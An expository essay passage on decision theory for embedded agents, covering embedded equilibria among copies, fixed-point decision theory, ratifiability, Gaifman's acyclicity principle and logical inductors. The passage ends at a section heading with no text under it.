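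Fourny proves that a game has at most one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome would be better for everyone. But some games have none. Suppose two friends want to meet but prefer different places, and if they miss each other, each would rather be at their own favourite. The procedure first deletes the outcome where each goes to the other's favourite, and then the one where each goes to their own, which leaves only the two meetings. Each friend could now guarantee the meeting they prefer by going to their own favourite, but neither remaining outcome gives both friends their preferred meeting, so the last round deletes both outcomes.

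The equilibrium describes what follows if a prediction varies with the choice, but not which real predictors make predictions that vary this way. Fourny notes that players who believe the assumptions will reach the equilibrium even if the assumptions are false. The assumptions also require perfect prediction, so they do not cover the 99% accurate predictor in Newcomb's problem.

### Agents that predict themselves

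Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that start out uncertain how similar other agents are to them. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from it. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about "universes". A universe assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and observations, so it includes the agent's policy π and an environment ν, which may contain other agents.

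The agent starts with a prior *w* over universes and updates it on its own acts as well as its observations. It evaluates an act by what it expects to observe given that it does that act, so it behaves as though its acts determined which universe it lives in. Every act must have positive probability after every possible history, because conditioning on an act with zero probability gives 0/0, as it does in EDT. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty.

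Their measure of functional similarity in a universe with policy π and environment ν is

*S* = log [*w*(π, ν) / (*w*(π) *w*(ν))]

*S* is positive if the agent thinks π and ν are more likely to occur together than if they were independent. The average of *S* over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much the agent would learn about one from knowing the other. If *S* is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

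For example, suppose there are only two policies, cooperating and defecting, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to have either. It gives probability 0.8 to the other player being its copy, and otherwise thinks the other player is equally likely to have either policy. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If it defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.1. Under these beliefs, cooperating was worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. The mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

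The mutual information does not show that the agents are similar in any ordinary sense. If the agent thought the other player would do the opposite with probability 0.9, the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits, but cooperating would be worth 0.3 and defecting 4.6. Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link could be arbitrary. They are mainly interested in agents with a common origin, such as two AI systems built from one base model, and agents that have found similar solutions to the same task.

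The measure also does not separate dependence from the evidence that CDT agents ignore. The gene reader, for example, fills the box for carriers of the one-boxing gene. The policy of one-boxing is therefore positively correlated with the full box, so *S* is positive, and an agent that conditions on its act will one-box. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential reasoning deliberately, partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and cannot easily represent interventions. They do not use FDT because they consider it hard to formalise in their setting. Their theory therefore counts the correlation with the gene, which FDT was designed to exclude.

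### Converging on cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, when it evaluates acts by conditioning on them.
- Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for what actually happens when all the agents follow their policies.

In the approximate version, the believed and actual probabilities of any event may differ by up to ε.

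Meulemans and colleagues' main convergence theorem concerns infinitely repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see every action. For any ε > 0, there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form an approximate equilibrium for the rest of the game. The theorem assumes a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. A grain of truth here means that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, including the agent's own policy. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can satisfy this assumption for a prior that covers every computable universe, and also construct an alternative to the oracles.

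Two copies playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrate the theorem. In this example, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Each agent cares only about the current round. It gives prior probability α to the other being its copy, and otherwise thinks the other's policy is an independent draw from some distribution. Let *m*ₖ be the probability that such a draw would defect in each of the first *k* rounds against an opponent that also defects. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

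β = α / (α + (1 − α)*m*ₖ)

When an agent cooperates, the probability that the other cooperates rises by β, which adds 2β to the agent's expected payoff. Defecting adds 1 whatever the other does, so the agent cooperates when β is above 1/2.

Suppose the prior probability α that the agents are copies is 10%, and that 2% of the independent policies would defect forever against a defector. Of the rest, half would cooperate in the first round, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. After three rounds of mutual defection, the agents' identical moves have raised β, the probability that they are copies, to about 44%, so both defect again. After four rounds β is about 58%, and both cooperate from the fifth round on.

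If α is 1%, β never rises above about 34%, and the copies defect forever. Their belief that they are probably different is false, but two independent policies that always defect would produce the same record. The theorem applies here too, because permanent defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to cooperate in the same way if it is uncertain how its observations depend on its acts. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent the hypothesis that its environment copies whatever it does, and it comes to believe, wrongly, that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. The embedded agent instead treats cooperating as evidence about a copy, but both agents act the same way and see the same things. So we cannot tell from an agent's conditional probabilities alone whether a link is causal, logical or due to a shared gene.

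### Whether copies are likely

The outcome for the two copies depends on α, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring simpler universes also favours a large value. Their universal agents give a universe a prior weight of 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description. Describing a universe with two identical agents takes one description of an agent and an instruction to use it twice, which is roughly half as long as a description of two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that the mutual information between policy and environment is always positive under such a prior.

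This argument favours copies less once all the alternative policies are counted. If a policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as one that pairs it with a particular different policy of that length. But there may be nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different policies of that length, and their combined weight counts against the copy hypothesis. The two agents in the example eventually cooperate only if α/(1 − α) is greater than the total weight of the independent policies that always defect. That weight may be large, because "always defect" has a very short description, so positive mutual information does not guarantee that this condition holds.

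Meulemans and colleagues also show that an agent whose beliefs include such links predicts at least as well, on average, as one that uses the same prior but ignores the links. The average is over universes weighted by the agent's own prior, so we can't infer from the result whether that prior is right about how common similar agents are.

### Beliefs about acts that nobody takes

Once two agents are certain to cooperate, their observations no longer show what would follow from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues address this as Spohn does, with a sequence of distributions that give every act some probability. But the choice of sequence can affect which act is better. Suppose mutual cooperation has probability 1 − ε. If the remaining ε goes to mutual defection, defecting is worth 1 in the limit. If it goes to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 5. (The other pairs of acts can have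 much smaller probabilities without changing these values.) Both sequences approach certain mutual cooperation, but cooperating is the better act only under the first.

The embedded equilibrium, a counterpart to the Nash equilibrium, uses a distribution *q* that describes how the agents' policies may be related, for example because the agents are kin or because a designer makes an agent play against itself. All the agents know *q*, and they use it only for acts that have probability zero under their actual policies. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma if the agents are copies under *q*, but mutual defection is the only one if, under *q*, the other agent's policy stays the same whatever the agent does.

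So *q* has much the same role as the graph in FDT. It specifies what varies with the agent's choice, and somebody has to supply it. If all the agents start from the same prior in a repeated game, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. But a shared prior can still be wrong about how the agents are related.

Mistaken beliefs about correlation can therefore persist in a subjective embedded equilibrium. Suppose two unrelated programs play one round, and each is sure that the other will make the same choice it does. Both cooperate, as both expected. In fact, either could have defected and received 5, because the other would still have cooperated. Defecting alone would have refuted the belief, but neither program defects because each expects the other to defect too.

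This problem also arises for beliefs that are not about similarity. Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games where players see every act and know their own payoffs. They showed that ordinary Bayesian players in these games can have false beliefs about acts they never take, but that some Nash equilibrium still produces the same play. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this result does not extend to embedded agents, which can reach subjective equilibria that match no embedded equilibrium.

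Meulemans and colleagues show that when agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, any deterministic policies can form a subjective embedded equilibrium in any environment, given suitable beliefs. An agent might believe, for instance, that any departure from its usual behaviour would be catastrophic. The same is true of the corresponding equilibria for ordinary Bayesian agents. Thompson sampling makes ordinary agents explore more, but Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting it to embedded agents for later work.

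## Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Some beliefs are correct only if somebody holds them. Suppose a placebo cures patients who believe that it will, even if they know it is a placebo, and does nothing for the rest. A patient who expects to recover is right, and so is one who expects to stay ill. A patient could not decide which to expect by learning more about the pill, though expecting to recover clearly has better results.

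An agent using fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) considers all the beliefs that would be correct if it held them, and adopts the best. Scott Garrabrant named the theory, and Abram Demski wrote it up in *FixDT*. Agents in a subjective embedded equilibrium can also hold self-confirming beliefs, but their priors and history determine which ones they hold.

### Belief maps

A Bayesian agent starts with a probability distribution. A FixDT agent starts with a belief map *b*, a function from the distributions it might adopt to those that would then be correct. It must choose a distribution *p* that meets two constraints:

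- Epistemic constraint: *p* is a fixed point of *b*, so *b*(*p*) = *p*.
- Instrumental constraint: no other fixed point has a higher expected utility, when we calculate each one's expected utility from its own probabilities.

An ordinary prior corresponds to a map that returns the same distribution whatever beliefs the agent adopts. That distribution is the only fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose.

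If *b* is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. For the paradoxical sentence "My probability for this sentence is below 1/2", Demski replaces the jump in the map with a steep but continuous fall, which has a fixed point near 1/2, and interprets continuity as a limit on how exactly the agent knows its own probabilities. (A set-valued map that meets Kakutani's conditions would also do.)

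An agent can average several maps, much as a Bayesian averages hypotheses. In Demski's example, one map moves the probability of an event X to 1/5 and otherwise changes as little as possible. Another rules out every case in which only one of X and a second event Y happens. Among distributions that give some probability to both events happening and some to neither happening, the average has only one fixed point, whatever the weights. At that point, X and Y each have probability 1/5, and it is certain that either both happen or neither does. So a map can express a single constraint without specifying the rest of the distribution.

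The agent should not ignore the epistemic constraint and adopt whichever *p* makes *b*(*p*) best. Suppose a student studies less the more confident she is of passing an exam, so that her chance of passing is 1 − *p*/2 when her confidence is *p*. If she were certain of failing, she would be certain to pass. But if she adopts *p* = 0 because it guarantees a pass, she is relying on the belief that she will pass, so her real confidence is 1 and her chance of passing is 1/2. The only belief she can hold while knowing its effect is the fixed point, *p* = 2/3.

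This reply assumes that the outcome depends on the belief the student reasons with. If her studying depended instead on a number she wrote on a card, writing 0 would be an ordinary act with good consequences.

### Acts as predictions

An agent also has to act. Demski would rather have it make only one decision than choose its beliefs by FixDT and then its acts by some other rule. The designer connects the agent's actuators, such as a robot's motors, to its probabilities, so that acts become self-fulfilling predictions.

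Suppose a motor runs with whatever probability *p* the robot assigns to the motor running. Then *b*(*p*) = *p* for every *p*, and the robot can adopt any value of *p*. If running is worth 3 and staying off is worth 2, the expected utility is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which is highest at *p* = 1. The robot becomes certain that the motor will run, so the motor runs. FixDT therefore recovers the usual rule of taking the act with the highest expected utility. The designer doesn't have to list the robot's possible acts, because an act is any part of the world that responds to the robot's probabilities.

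*On decision-prediction fixed points* makes a similar suggestion informally, and adds that a person who can predict themselves well enough should never suffer from weakness of will. A commenter objected that people can correctly predict that they will stay in bed and still wish they would get up. In FixDT's terms, "I will get up" is not a fixed point for such a person.

The map *b* determines what varies with the agent's beliefs, so it also determines what FixDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Let *p* be the probability the agent gives to one-boxing, and suppose it one-boxes with that probability. If *b* also makes the forecast match the act with 99% accuracy, the expected values are the same as EDT's and the agent one-boxes. If *b* instead keeps the probability of a full box constant, the agent two-boxes for the same reason as a CDT agent. FixDT permits either map, so its recommendation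 depends on which one is used, just as functional decision theory's recommendation depends on the graph.

Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, if each player's map ties the other player's probability of cooperating to its own, each can select the fixed point at which both cooperate. Demski considers this little better than what EDT offers when agents believe their acts are correlated. He knows of no account of how agents would learn to cooperate on either basis.

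### A motor that responds to confidence

Actuators need not copy the agent's probabilities exactly. Suppose a motor runs with probability *b*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³, so that a confident prediction in either direction has more than a proportionate effect. Setting this equal to *p* and rearranging gives

*p*(2*p* − 1)(*p* − 1) = 0

so the fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot wants the motor to run, FixDT tells it to adopt 1.

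If we start at 0.6 and apply *b* repeatedly, we get about 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and 0.90, and the values keep rising towards 1. If we start at 0.4, they fall towards 0. So 0 and 1 are attracting fixed points and 1/2 is repelling. We can also tell this from the slope of *b*, which is 6*p*(1 − *p*). A fixed point attracts if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels if it is steeper. The slope is 0 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and 3/2 at *p* = 1/2.

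Now suppose the robot does not know which map is true. It gives equal weight to the true map and a false one, *p*/2, under which the motor runs half as often as the robot expects.

| Robot's probability *p* | True map | False map | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.75 | 0.844 | 0.375 | 0.609 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The average is below *p* everywhere except at 0, so 0 is its only fixed point. The robot therefore has to believe that the motor will stay off, and the motor does stay off. Both maps gave this outcome probability 1, so seeing it gives the robot no reason to change their weights. The robot can repeat the experiment forever without finding out that it could have run the motor.

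If the true map has weight *w*, the average has fixed points other than 0 only when *w* is at least 0.8. When *w* is 0.9, the best fixed point is about 0.94. At that point the motor runs about 99% of the time, while the false map gives it only a 47% chance of running. If the robot then updates by Bayes' rule, *w* rises to about 0.95 if the motor runs and drops to about 0.16 if it fails. After a failure, the robot is stuck at 0.

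Demski uses a map of this kind to argue that FixDT agents cannot generally learn the truth. In his example, the true map has a good fixed point and a bad one, and the false map moves every distribution halfway to the bad one. If the agent gives the false map enough weight, the good fixed point disappears. The two maps agree at the bad fixed point, so the false map never loses credibility there.

### Which fixed points an agent can learn

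The robot sees only whether the motor runs, so it cannot try out each *p*, read off *b*(*p*) and fit a curve. Demski therefore considers an agent that rewards its component maps for pushing its probabilities towards what then happens, much as a logical inductor rewards successful traders. If the agent's probability is 1/2, a component that would have lowered it to 1/3 gains weight when the motor stays off. The true map leaves the probability unchanged at each of its fixed points, so it gets no such reward there.

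Near an attracting point, the agent gets useful feedback. When the robot above is 90% confident, the motor runs 97% of the time, so maps that push its confidence towards 1 do well on average. Near the repelling point at 1/2, the feedback favours moving further away. When the robot is 55% confident, the motor runs 57.5% of the time. Demski concludes that agents may be able to learn the attracting points but not the rest. He presents this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof, and adds that the attracting points may be terrible and the repelling ones wonderful.

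Vanessa Kosoy, in a comment on *FixDT*, doesn't see what is so bad about keeping to attracting points, and sketches how an agent might learn to use them. The agent watches two systems, A and B, each of which takes one of two positions in every round. It believes that it controls one of them and that the other is a fair coin, but not which is which. The controlled system takes a position with probability *f*(*x*) when the agent gives that position probability *x*. One suitable response is

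*f*(*x*) = 1/2 + (1/2)∛(2*x* − 1)

for which 0 and 1 attract and 1/2 repels. The agent starts by giving each hypothesis a weight of 1/2.

For both A and B, a fixed point of the averaged map satisfies *x* = *f*(*x*)/2 + 1/4, and the best solution is about 0.68. The agent therefore begins by expecting each system to take the position it wants 68% of the time. If the agent controls A, then A takes that position about 85% of the time and B does half the time. Suppose that in the first round A lands where the agent wants it and B does not. The agent then gives 85% weight to the hypothesis that it controls A. In its best fixed point, the probability of the position it wants is now 89% for A and only 53% for B. As the record grows, the agent comes to control A and treats B as a coin flip.

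If *f*(*x*) were instead 1/2 + (1/2)(2*x* − 1)³, the fixed points at 0 and 1 would repel and the one at 1/2 would attract. The averaged map would then have only one fixed point, with both systems at 1/2, so the agent would have no other fixed point to choose.

Kosoy's agent learns because its two hypotheses make different predictions at the fixed point it adopts. In the motor example, the hypotheses make the same prediction at the adopted fixed point. The robot with equal weights stays at 0 and never gets near 1, even though both are attracting fixed points of the true map. Restricting the choice to attracting points would therefore not help it.

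Another commenter compared the problem to an absurd stunt that would create utopia through an exception to the laws of physics. No agent will ever discover this, and nobody counts that as a flaw in the agent's decision theory. The commenter also argued that an agent could find a repelling point by exploring. If its beliefs push outward everywhere on a closed surface, a fixed point must lie inside, and the agent can test guesses about where. Demski accepted the comparison with the stunt, provided the agent would never try it. But he replied that exploration cannot confirm a fixed point the agent did not already believe in, unless the agent adopts beliefs that violate the epistemic constraint. For example, the robot with equal weights could adopt a probability of 0.4 and see the motor run 35% of the time instead of the false map's 20%, but it would first have to adopt that probability while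 considering it wrong.

### Friendlier actuators and biased forecasts

Demski also considers borrowing from active inference, a neuroscience theory that organisms act by predicting their own movements and then fulfilling the predictions. These predictions are biased towards success. FixDT could put this bias in the actuators or in the probabilities.

An actuator that copies the agent's probability makes every value a fixed point, but none is attracting. Suppose instead that the motor runs with probability 0.9*p* + 0.1. The only fixed point is then 1, and it is attracting. If running the motor is the best act, the robot can now learn to do it, and it loses nothing important by being unable to learn worse acts. But the actuator has to favour whatever act is best in each situation, so it must work out which act that is. Demski points out that it might as well choose the best act given the agent's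 beliefs, which brings us back to ordinary decision theory.

Biasing the probabilities has a different drawback. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. The reporters are honest, and when several forecasts would be accurate, they pick the one with the fewest runs. But about 5% more runs occur than they forecast, so if they base each forecast on the latest count, the number of runs grows by about 5% each time. The executives therefore ask for forecasts 10% below the honest figure, which makes the number of runs fall by about 5.5% each time instead.

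These reduced numbers are not calibrated, so it is unclear why anyone should call them probabilities. Viewers who learn about the policy can also adjust the forecasts back up, and then the bank runs return. Whether the bias works depends on whether the world responds to the published figure or to the belief behind it. Demski has no general answer to this.

### Choice as an equilibrium of deliberation

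Philosophers had earlier described rational choice as a belief about one's own act that survives reflection. Richard Jeffrey, whose evidential theory of decision makes no use of causes, proposed a maxim of ratifiability in the early 1980s. Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, describes it as telling an agent to make decisions that he can ratify once he has made them. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* gives the rule in two stages:

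1. Eliminate every act A for which some other act would look better to an agent that knew it had chosen A.
2. Of the acts that remain, take the one with the highest expected utility.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has chosen to one-box assigns a probability of 0.99 to the opaque box being full. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that has chosen to two-box assigns a probability of 0.01 to the box being full. Two-boxing is then worth $11,000 and one-boxing $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable, and Jeffrey's agent takes both boxes.

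FixDT's two constraints follow the same order as these stages, but its first test is weaker. Jeffrey's agent asks whether it could gain by changing its act while its beliefs about the box stayed the same. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) accordingly describes a ratifiable act as one that maximises expected utility on the hypothesis that the agent performs it, with the state of the world held independent of the act. A FixDT agent asks only whether its beliefs would be correct if it held them, and then compares one complete set of beliefs with another. If its map ties the forecast to its act, the belief that it will one-box passes the first test.

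Some problems have no ratifiable act. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to leave. As soon as the agent settles on one box, the other looks better. Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius describe a process of deliberation that can handle such cases. The agent starts with some probability of taking each box, works out which looks better, shifts its probabilities towards that one and repeats. If *p* is its probability of taking the left box, the right box is worth $100*p* and the left $100(1 − *p*). Deliberation pushes *p* towards 1/2 from either side, where the agent is indifferent.

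Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He finds that standard EDT violates this principle and standard CDT does not. A one-boxer, for instance, knows she will wish she had taken the other $1,000 too, whatever the opaque box holds. The published version calls both theories unsatisfactory and proposes a new one, from which standard game theory follows under certain conditions. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects to defending CDT by appealing to deliberation that ends in a mixed decision. He argues that in many of the cases this defence is meant to cover, it relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utility.

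The outcome of deliberation can also depend on the agent's initial credences. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $60 in the left box if it expects the agent to take that box, and otherwise puts $100 in the right box. If *p* is the agent's credence that it will take the left box, the left box is worth $60*p* and the right $100(1 − *p*), so the left looks better whenever *p* is above 0.625. An agent that starts at 0.7 therefore becomes more confident that it will take the left box, and ends up with $60. Both acts are ratifiable, so Jeffrey's second stage selects the right box, which yields $100. A FixDT agent whose map ties the forecast to its act also chooses the right box, because it considers all the fixed points instead of moving towards the nearest one.

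In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined similar cases purely as questions about what it is rational to believe. In Leap, Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of jumping across is exactly his degree of belief that he will make it. Every degree of belief *x* is therefore a fixed point. One way to choose among them is to minimize expected inaccuracy. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared difference between *x* and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), its expected value is *x*(1 − *x*), which is lowest at 0 and at 1. Accuracy alone therefore gives Bob no reason to prefer certain success to certain death, but FixDT's instrumental constraint requires him to be sure of success.

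The epistemic constraint matters more in another of her cases, Embezzlement. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague is guilty of theft. The more strongly the colleague expects Charlie to believe he is guilty, the more likely he is to have scrambled files from which she could learn a great deal. Charlie's beliefs would be more accurate overall if she could believe he was innocent. FixDT does not let her accept one inaccurate belief to make the others more accurate, because on any map that respects her evidence, the correct probability of guilt is 1 whatever she believes.

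### Reasons that refer to the choice itself

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, argues that a rational agent should leave such loops out of its deliberation instead of looking for a point where they settle. In his first example, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two such boxes, and a trustworthy perfect reasoner promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if it earned the $100 it would be the rational choice, so it wouldn't earn the $100. The same reasoning then applies to taking two. Gaifman concludes that Adam cannot use the promise as a reason for either choice, and should take the $20.

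Now suppose the $100 rewards acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes, expects the bonus and gets it, so there is no contradiction. Gaifman still thinks the bonus gives Adam no extra reason to act. If the second box were stuck, Adam should not pay a locksmith $11 to get at the $10 inside. Paying would be irrational and would cost him the bonus too. Gaifman compares the earlier offer to the liar sentence and this one to "This sentence is true". That sentence can consistently be either true or false, but he regards it as no less defective than the liar.

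In a more realistic case, a friend asks Eve for a loan. Lending has an expected utility of 8.9 by Eve's estimates and −3.3 by those of Cassandra, an expert with a good record. Eve gives Cassandra's estimates a weight of 0.8, which makes the expected utility −0.86, so she should refuse. But Cassandra has also predicted that Eve will lend the money. Refusing would make that prediction wrong and lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7, which would raise the expected utility of lending to 0.36, so Eve should lend. But lending would confirm the prediction and restore Cassandra's weight to 0.8, so Eve should refuse.

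Eve could look for a fixed point by randomising. If Cassandra's weight rose linearly from 0.7 to 0.8 as the probability of lending rose from 0 to 1, Eve would be indifferent between lending and refusing at a probability of about 0.3. Gaifman says Eve should disregard the second prediction and refuse. She cannot use an expert's advice to make a choice and also use that choice as evidence about the expert.

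His acyclicity principle generalises this. An agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the option, but not essentially to the agent's choosing it. He makes an exception for signalling, as when somebody goes to the airport to show a friend that they chose to come. The principle implies that an agent should not use probabilities for its own choice while deliberating, a view that Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn also defended. It also implies that an agent must treat its choice as probabilistically independent of every event on which it judges the choice to have no bearing.

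FixDT explicitly breaks this rule, since its agents choose by comparing probabilities for their own acts. The violation is harmless in the simple motor case. The robot adopts *p* = 1 because the motor will then run, and we could restate that reason without mentioning the belief. We cannot do the same in Leap, because Bob's confidence is what gets him across. Gaifman holds that nobody can try to have an intention in order to have that intention, and the same could be true of confidence. If so, FixDT identifies the best belief for Bob without giving him a way to adopt it.

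In the prisoner's dilemma, Gaifman rejects the argument that twins should cooperate because they reason alike. He says the argument can't avoid referring to the player's own choosing, and that it undermines itself because the player can go on to reason that the twin will follow it and cooperate, so the player should defect. He also denies that similarity makes two choices depend on each other, since two identical coins tossed in separate rooms land independently.

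The comparison with coins does not fit two runs of one deterministic program. Gaifman allows an argument for cooperating if some fact other than the players' reasons makes them likely to do the same thing. A shared program seems to be such a fact, because a player can establish it by comparing code, without predicting how either run will reason.

Gaifman also one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. He drops the perfect predictor, which he thinks brings in a needless cycle, and imagines that Eve has watched many rounds in which one-boxers found the large sum and two-boxers didn't. If she judged that her choice had no bearing on what she finds, the acyclicity principle would forbid her to use this record. But Gaifman doubts that she can claim this given all the evidence, and he counts the contents of the box among the things her choice affects, even though they were settled earlier. His principle therefore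 doesn't determine which events an agent's choice affects, and in Newcomb's problem he relies on repeated trials to show that.

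## Learning logical dependence from experience

Gaifman's Eve has seen many rounds of Newcomb's problem, and she uses that record to judge what her choice affects. Functional decision theory needs someone to supply a graph for this, and FixDT needs a belief map. An agent that faces a long series of decisions might need neither if it could learn from experience how predictions vary with its choices. To learn this, it needs reasonable beliefs about computations it cannot finish, including its own.

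### A market in mathematical sentences

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe an algorithm that forms such beliefs by running an imaginary market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm prices each sentence every day, and a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7. A slow theorem prover runs alongside the market, and by day *n* it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n* characters.

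The traders are programs that decide how much to buy or sell based on past and present prices. They can be useful without determining which sentences are true. For example, a trader might compare the prices of a sentence φ and its double negation ¬¬φ, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. An efficient trader's computing time on day *n* grows at most polynomially in *n*.

We value a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems listed so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all these assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader can lose only what it spends before the theorem prover lists the sentence, and it gains 50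 cents every day after that.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once "φ or ψ" is on the list.

A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that anyone whose beliefs break them will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this standard by requiring protection only against bets that an efficient algorithm could find.

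### How the algorithm sets prices

The prices depend on what the traders do, and the traders respond to the prices. Some traders could profit whatever the price. For example, a trader could buy one share of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" if its price is below 50 cents, and sell one share otherwise. The algorithm therefore includes only traders whose orders vary continuously with the prices. In effect, each trader can measure prices only with limited precision.

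The algorithm combines the traders into one, keeping each within a budget and adding more of them over time. For a single sentence, let *T*(*p*) be the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at price *p*, with a negative number for sales. The algorithm looks for a fixed point of the function

*f*(*p*) = max(0, min(1, *p* + *T*(*p*)))

This function raises the price if the trader wants to buy and lowers it if the trader wants to sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Since *f* is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. At a fixed point, the combined trader either makes no trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit.

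For example, suppose one trader buys 2(0.9 − *p*) shares and another buys 0.3 − *p*. Their combined order is 2.1 − 3*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.7. At that price the first trader buys 0.4 shares and the second sells 0.4.

The same argument works for many sentences at once. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, so its total gain stays below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues construct the combined trader so that it would exploit the market if any efficient trader could. Since its gains are bounded, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

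### What a logical inductor knows about itself

The prices of a logical inductor converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. They can also reflect patterns long before those patterns are proved. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, for example, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to "the *n*th digit of π is 7" for large *n*.

The inductor also learns about its own prices, for any efficiently computable list of sentences with one sentence for each day. If today's sentence has a price of 0.72, the inductor will eventually assign a probability near 1 to the claim that this price lies between 0.7 and 0.74, and the error shrinks towards zero over time. Christiano and his co-authors had shown that a system of probabilities could describe itself with only infinitesimal errors, but they had no way to compute it. A logical inductor is computable, but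 it describes its own prices accurately only in the long run.

The inductor handles paradoxical sentences in a similar way. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day *n* is below 80 cents". The price of χₙ on day *n* converges to 80 cents as *n* grows, and gets so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of 80 cents it is on.

Logical inductors also come to trust their later beliefs. Roughly, an inductor's current probability for φ, given that it will later assign φ a probability above 95%, is at least 95%. The precise theorem uses a gradual cut-off at 95% instead of a sharp one, because a paradoxical sentence about the later probability could make the sharp version false.

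None of this determines the inductor's probabilities conditional on an impossible supposition, such as that Fermat's last theorem is false. They may be sensible while the proof is still missing, but the probability of the supposition then goes to 0, and Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee about probabilities conditional on it. They also point out that the algorithm is far too slow to use and doesn't decide what to think about.

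### Bets on acts that the agent does not take

The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor is to follow EDT. Let *A* be the agent's act on day *n* and *U* its utility. The agent uses that day's prices to calculate E(*U* | *A* = *a*) for each act *a*, then takes the act with the highest value.

Garrabrant (2017) shows in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this agent can keep taking $5 when it could have had $10. This happens because of how the market prices conditional statements. A trader that wants to bet on X given *A* can buy one share of "*A* and X" and sell *c* shares of *A*, where *c* is the conditional probability. If the prices match *c*, the trade costs nothing up front. If *A* then turns out false, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader breaks even.

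Suppose one trader holds most of the wealth in the market.

1. The trader bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10.
2. No other trader is rich enough to move these prices much, so the agent expects about $5 from the $5 bill and about $0 from the $10 bill.
3. The agent takes the $5.
4. The bet about the $5 bill was accurate. The bet about the $10 bill is void.
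5. The trader has lost nothing, and can make the same bets the next day.

A sensible trader could bet that the $10 bill is worth $10, but that bet would be void too, so nobody can profit from the error. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion even though the agent's belief about the $10 bill is false. Garrabrant considers this another form of the problem that spurious proofs cause for proof-searching agents.

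Readers pointed out that a logical inductor could avoid the error in this case by assigning probability 1 to whatever the theorem prover has listed, since "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" has an easy proof. The example is meant to stand for decisions where no such proof is available in time and the agent has to generalise from experience. Another reader proposed making the market assign every act a probability of at least ε. That would not make the rich trader lose money, because a conditional bet loses money only if the agent does the act.

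One can also doubt that a single trader would ever become so rich. Garrabrant proves only that some logical inductor behaves this way, and a commenter defends such worst-case examples because the ordinary behaviour of these markets is hard to analyse. But the example shows that the criterion alone does not ensure that the agent has correct beliefs about acts it avoids.

### Forced exploration

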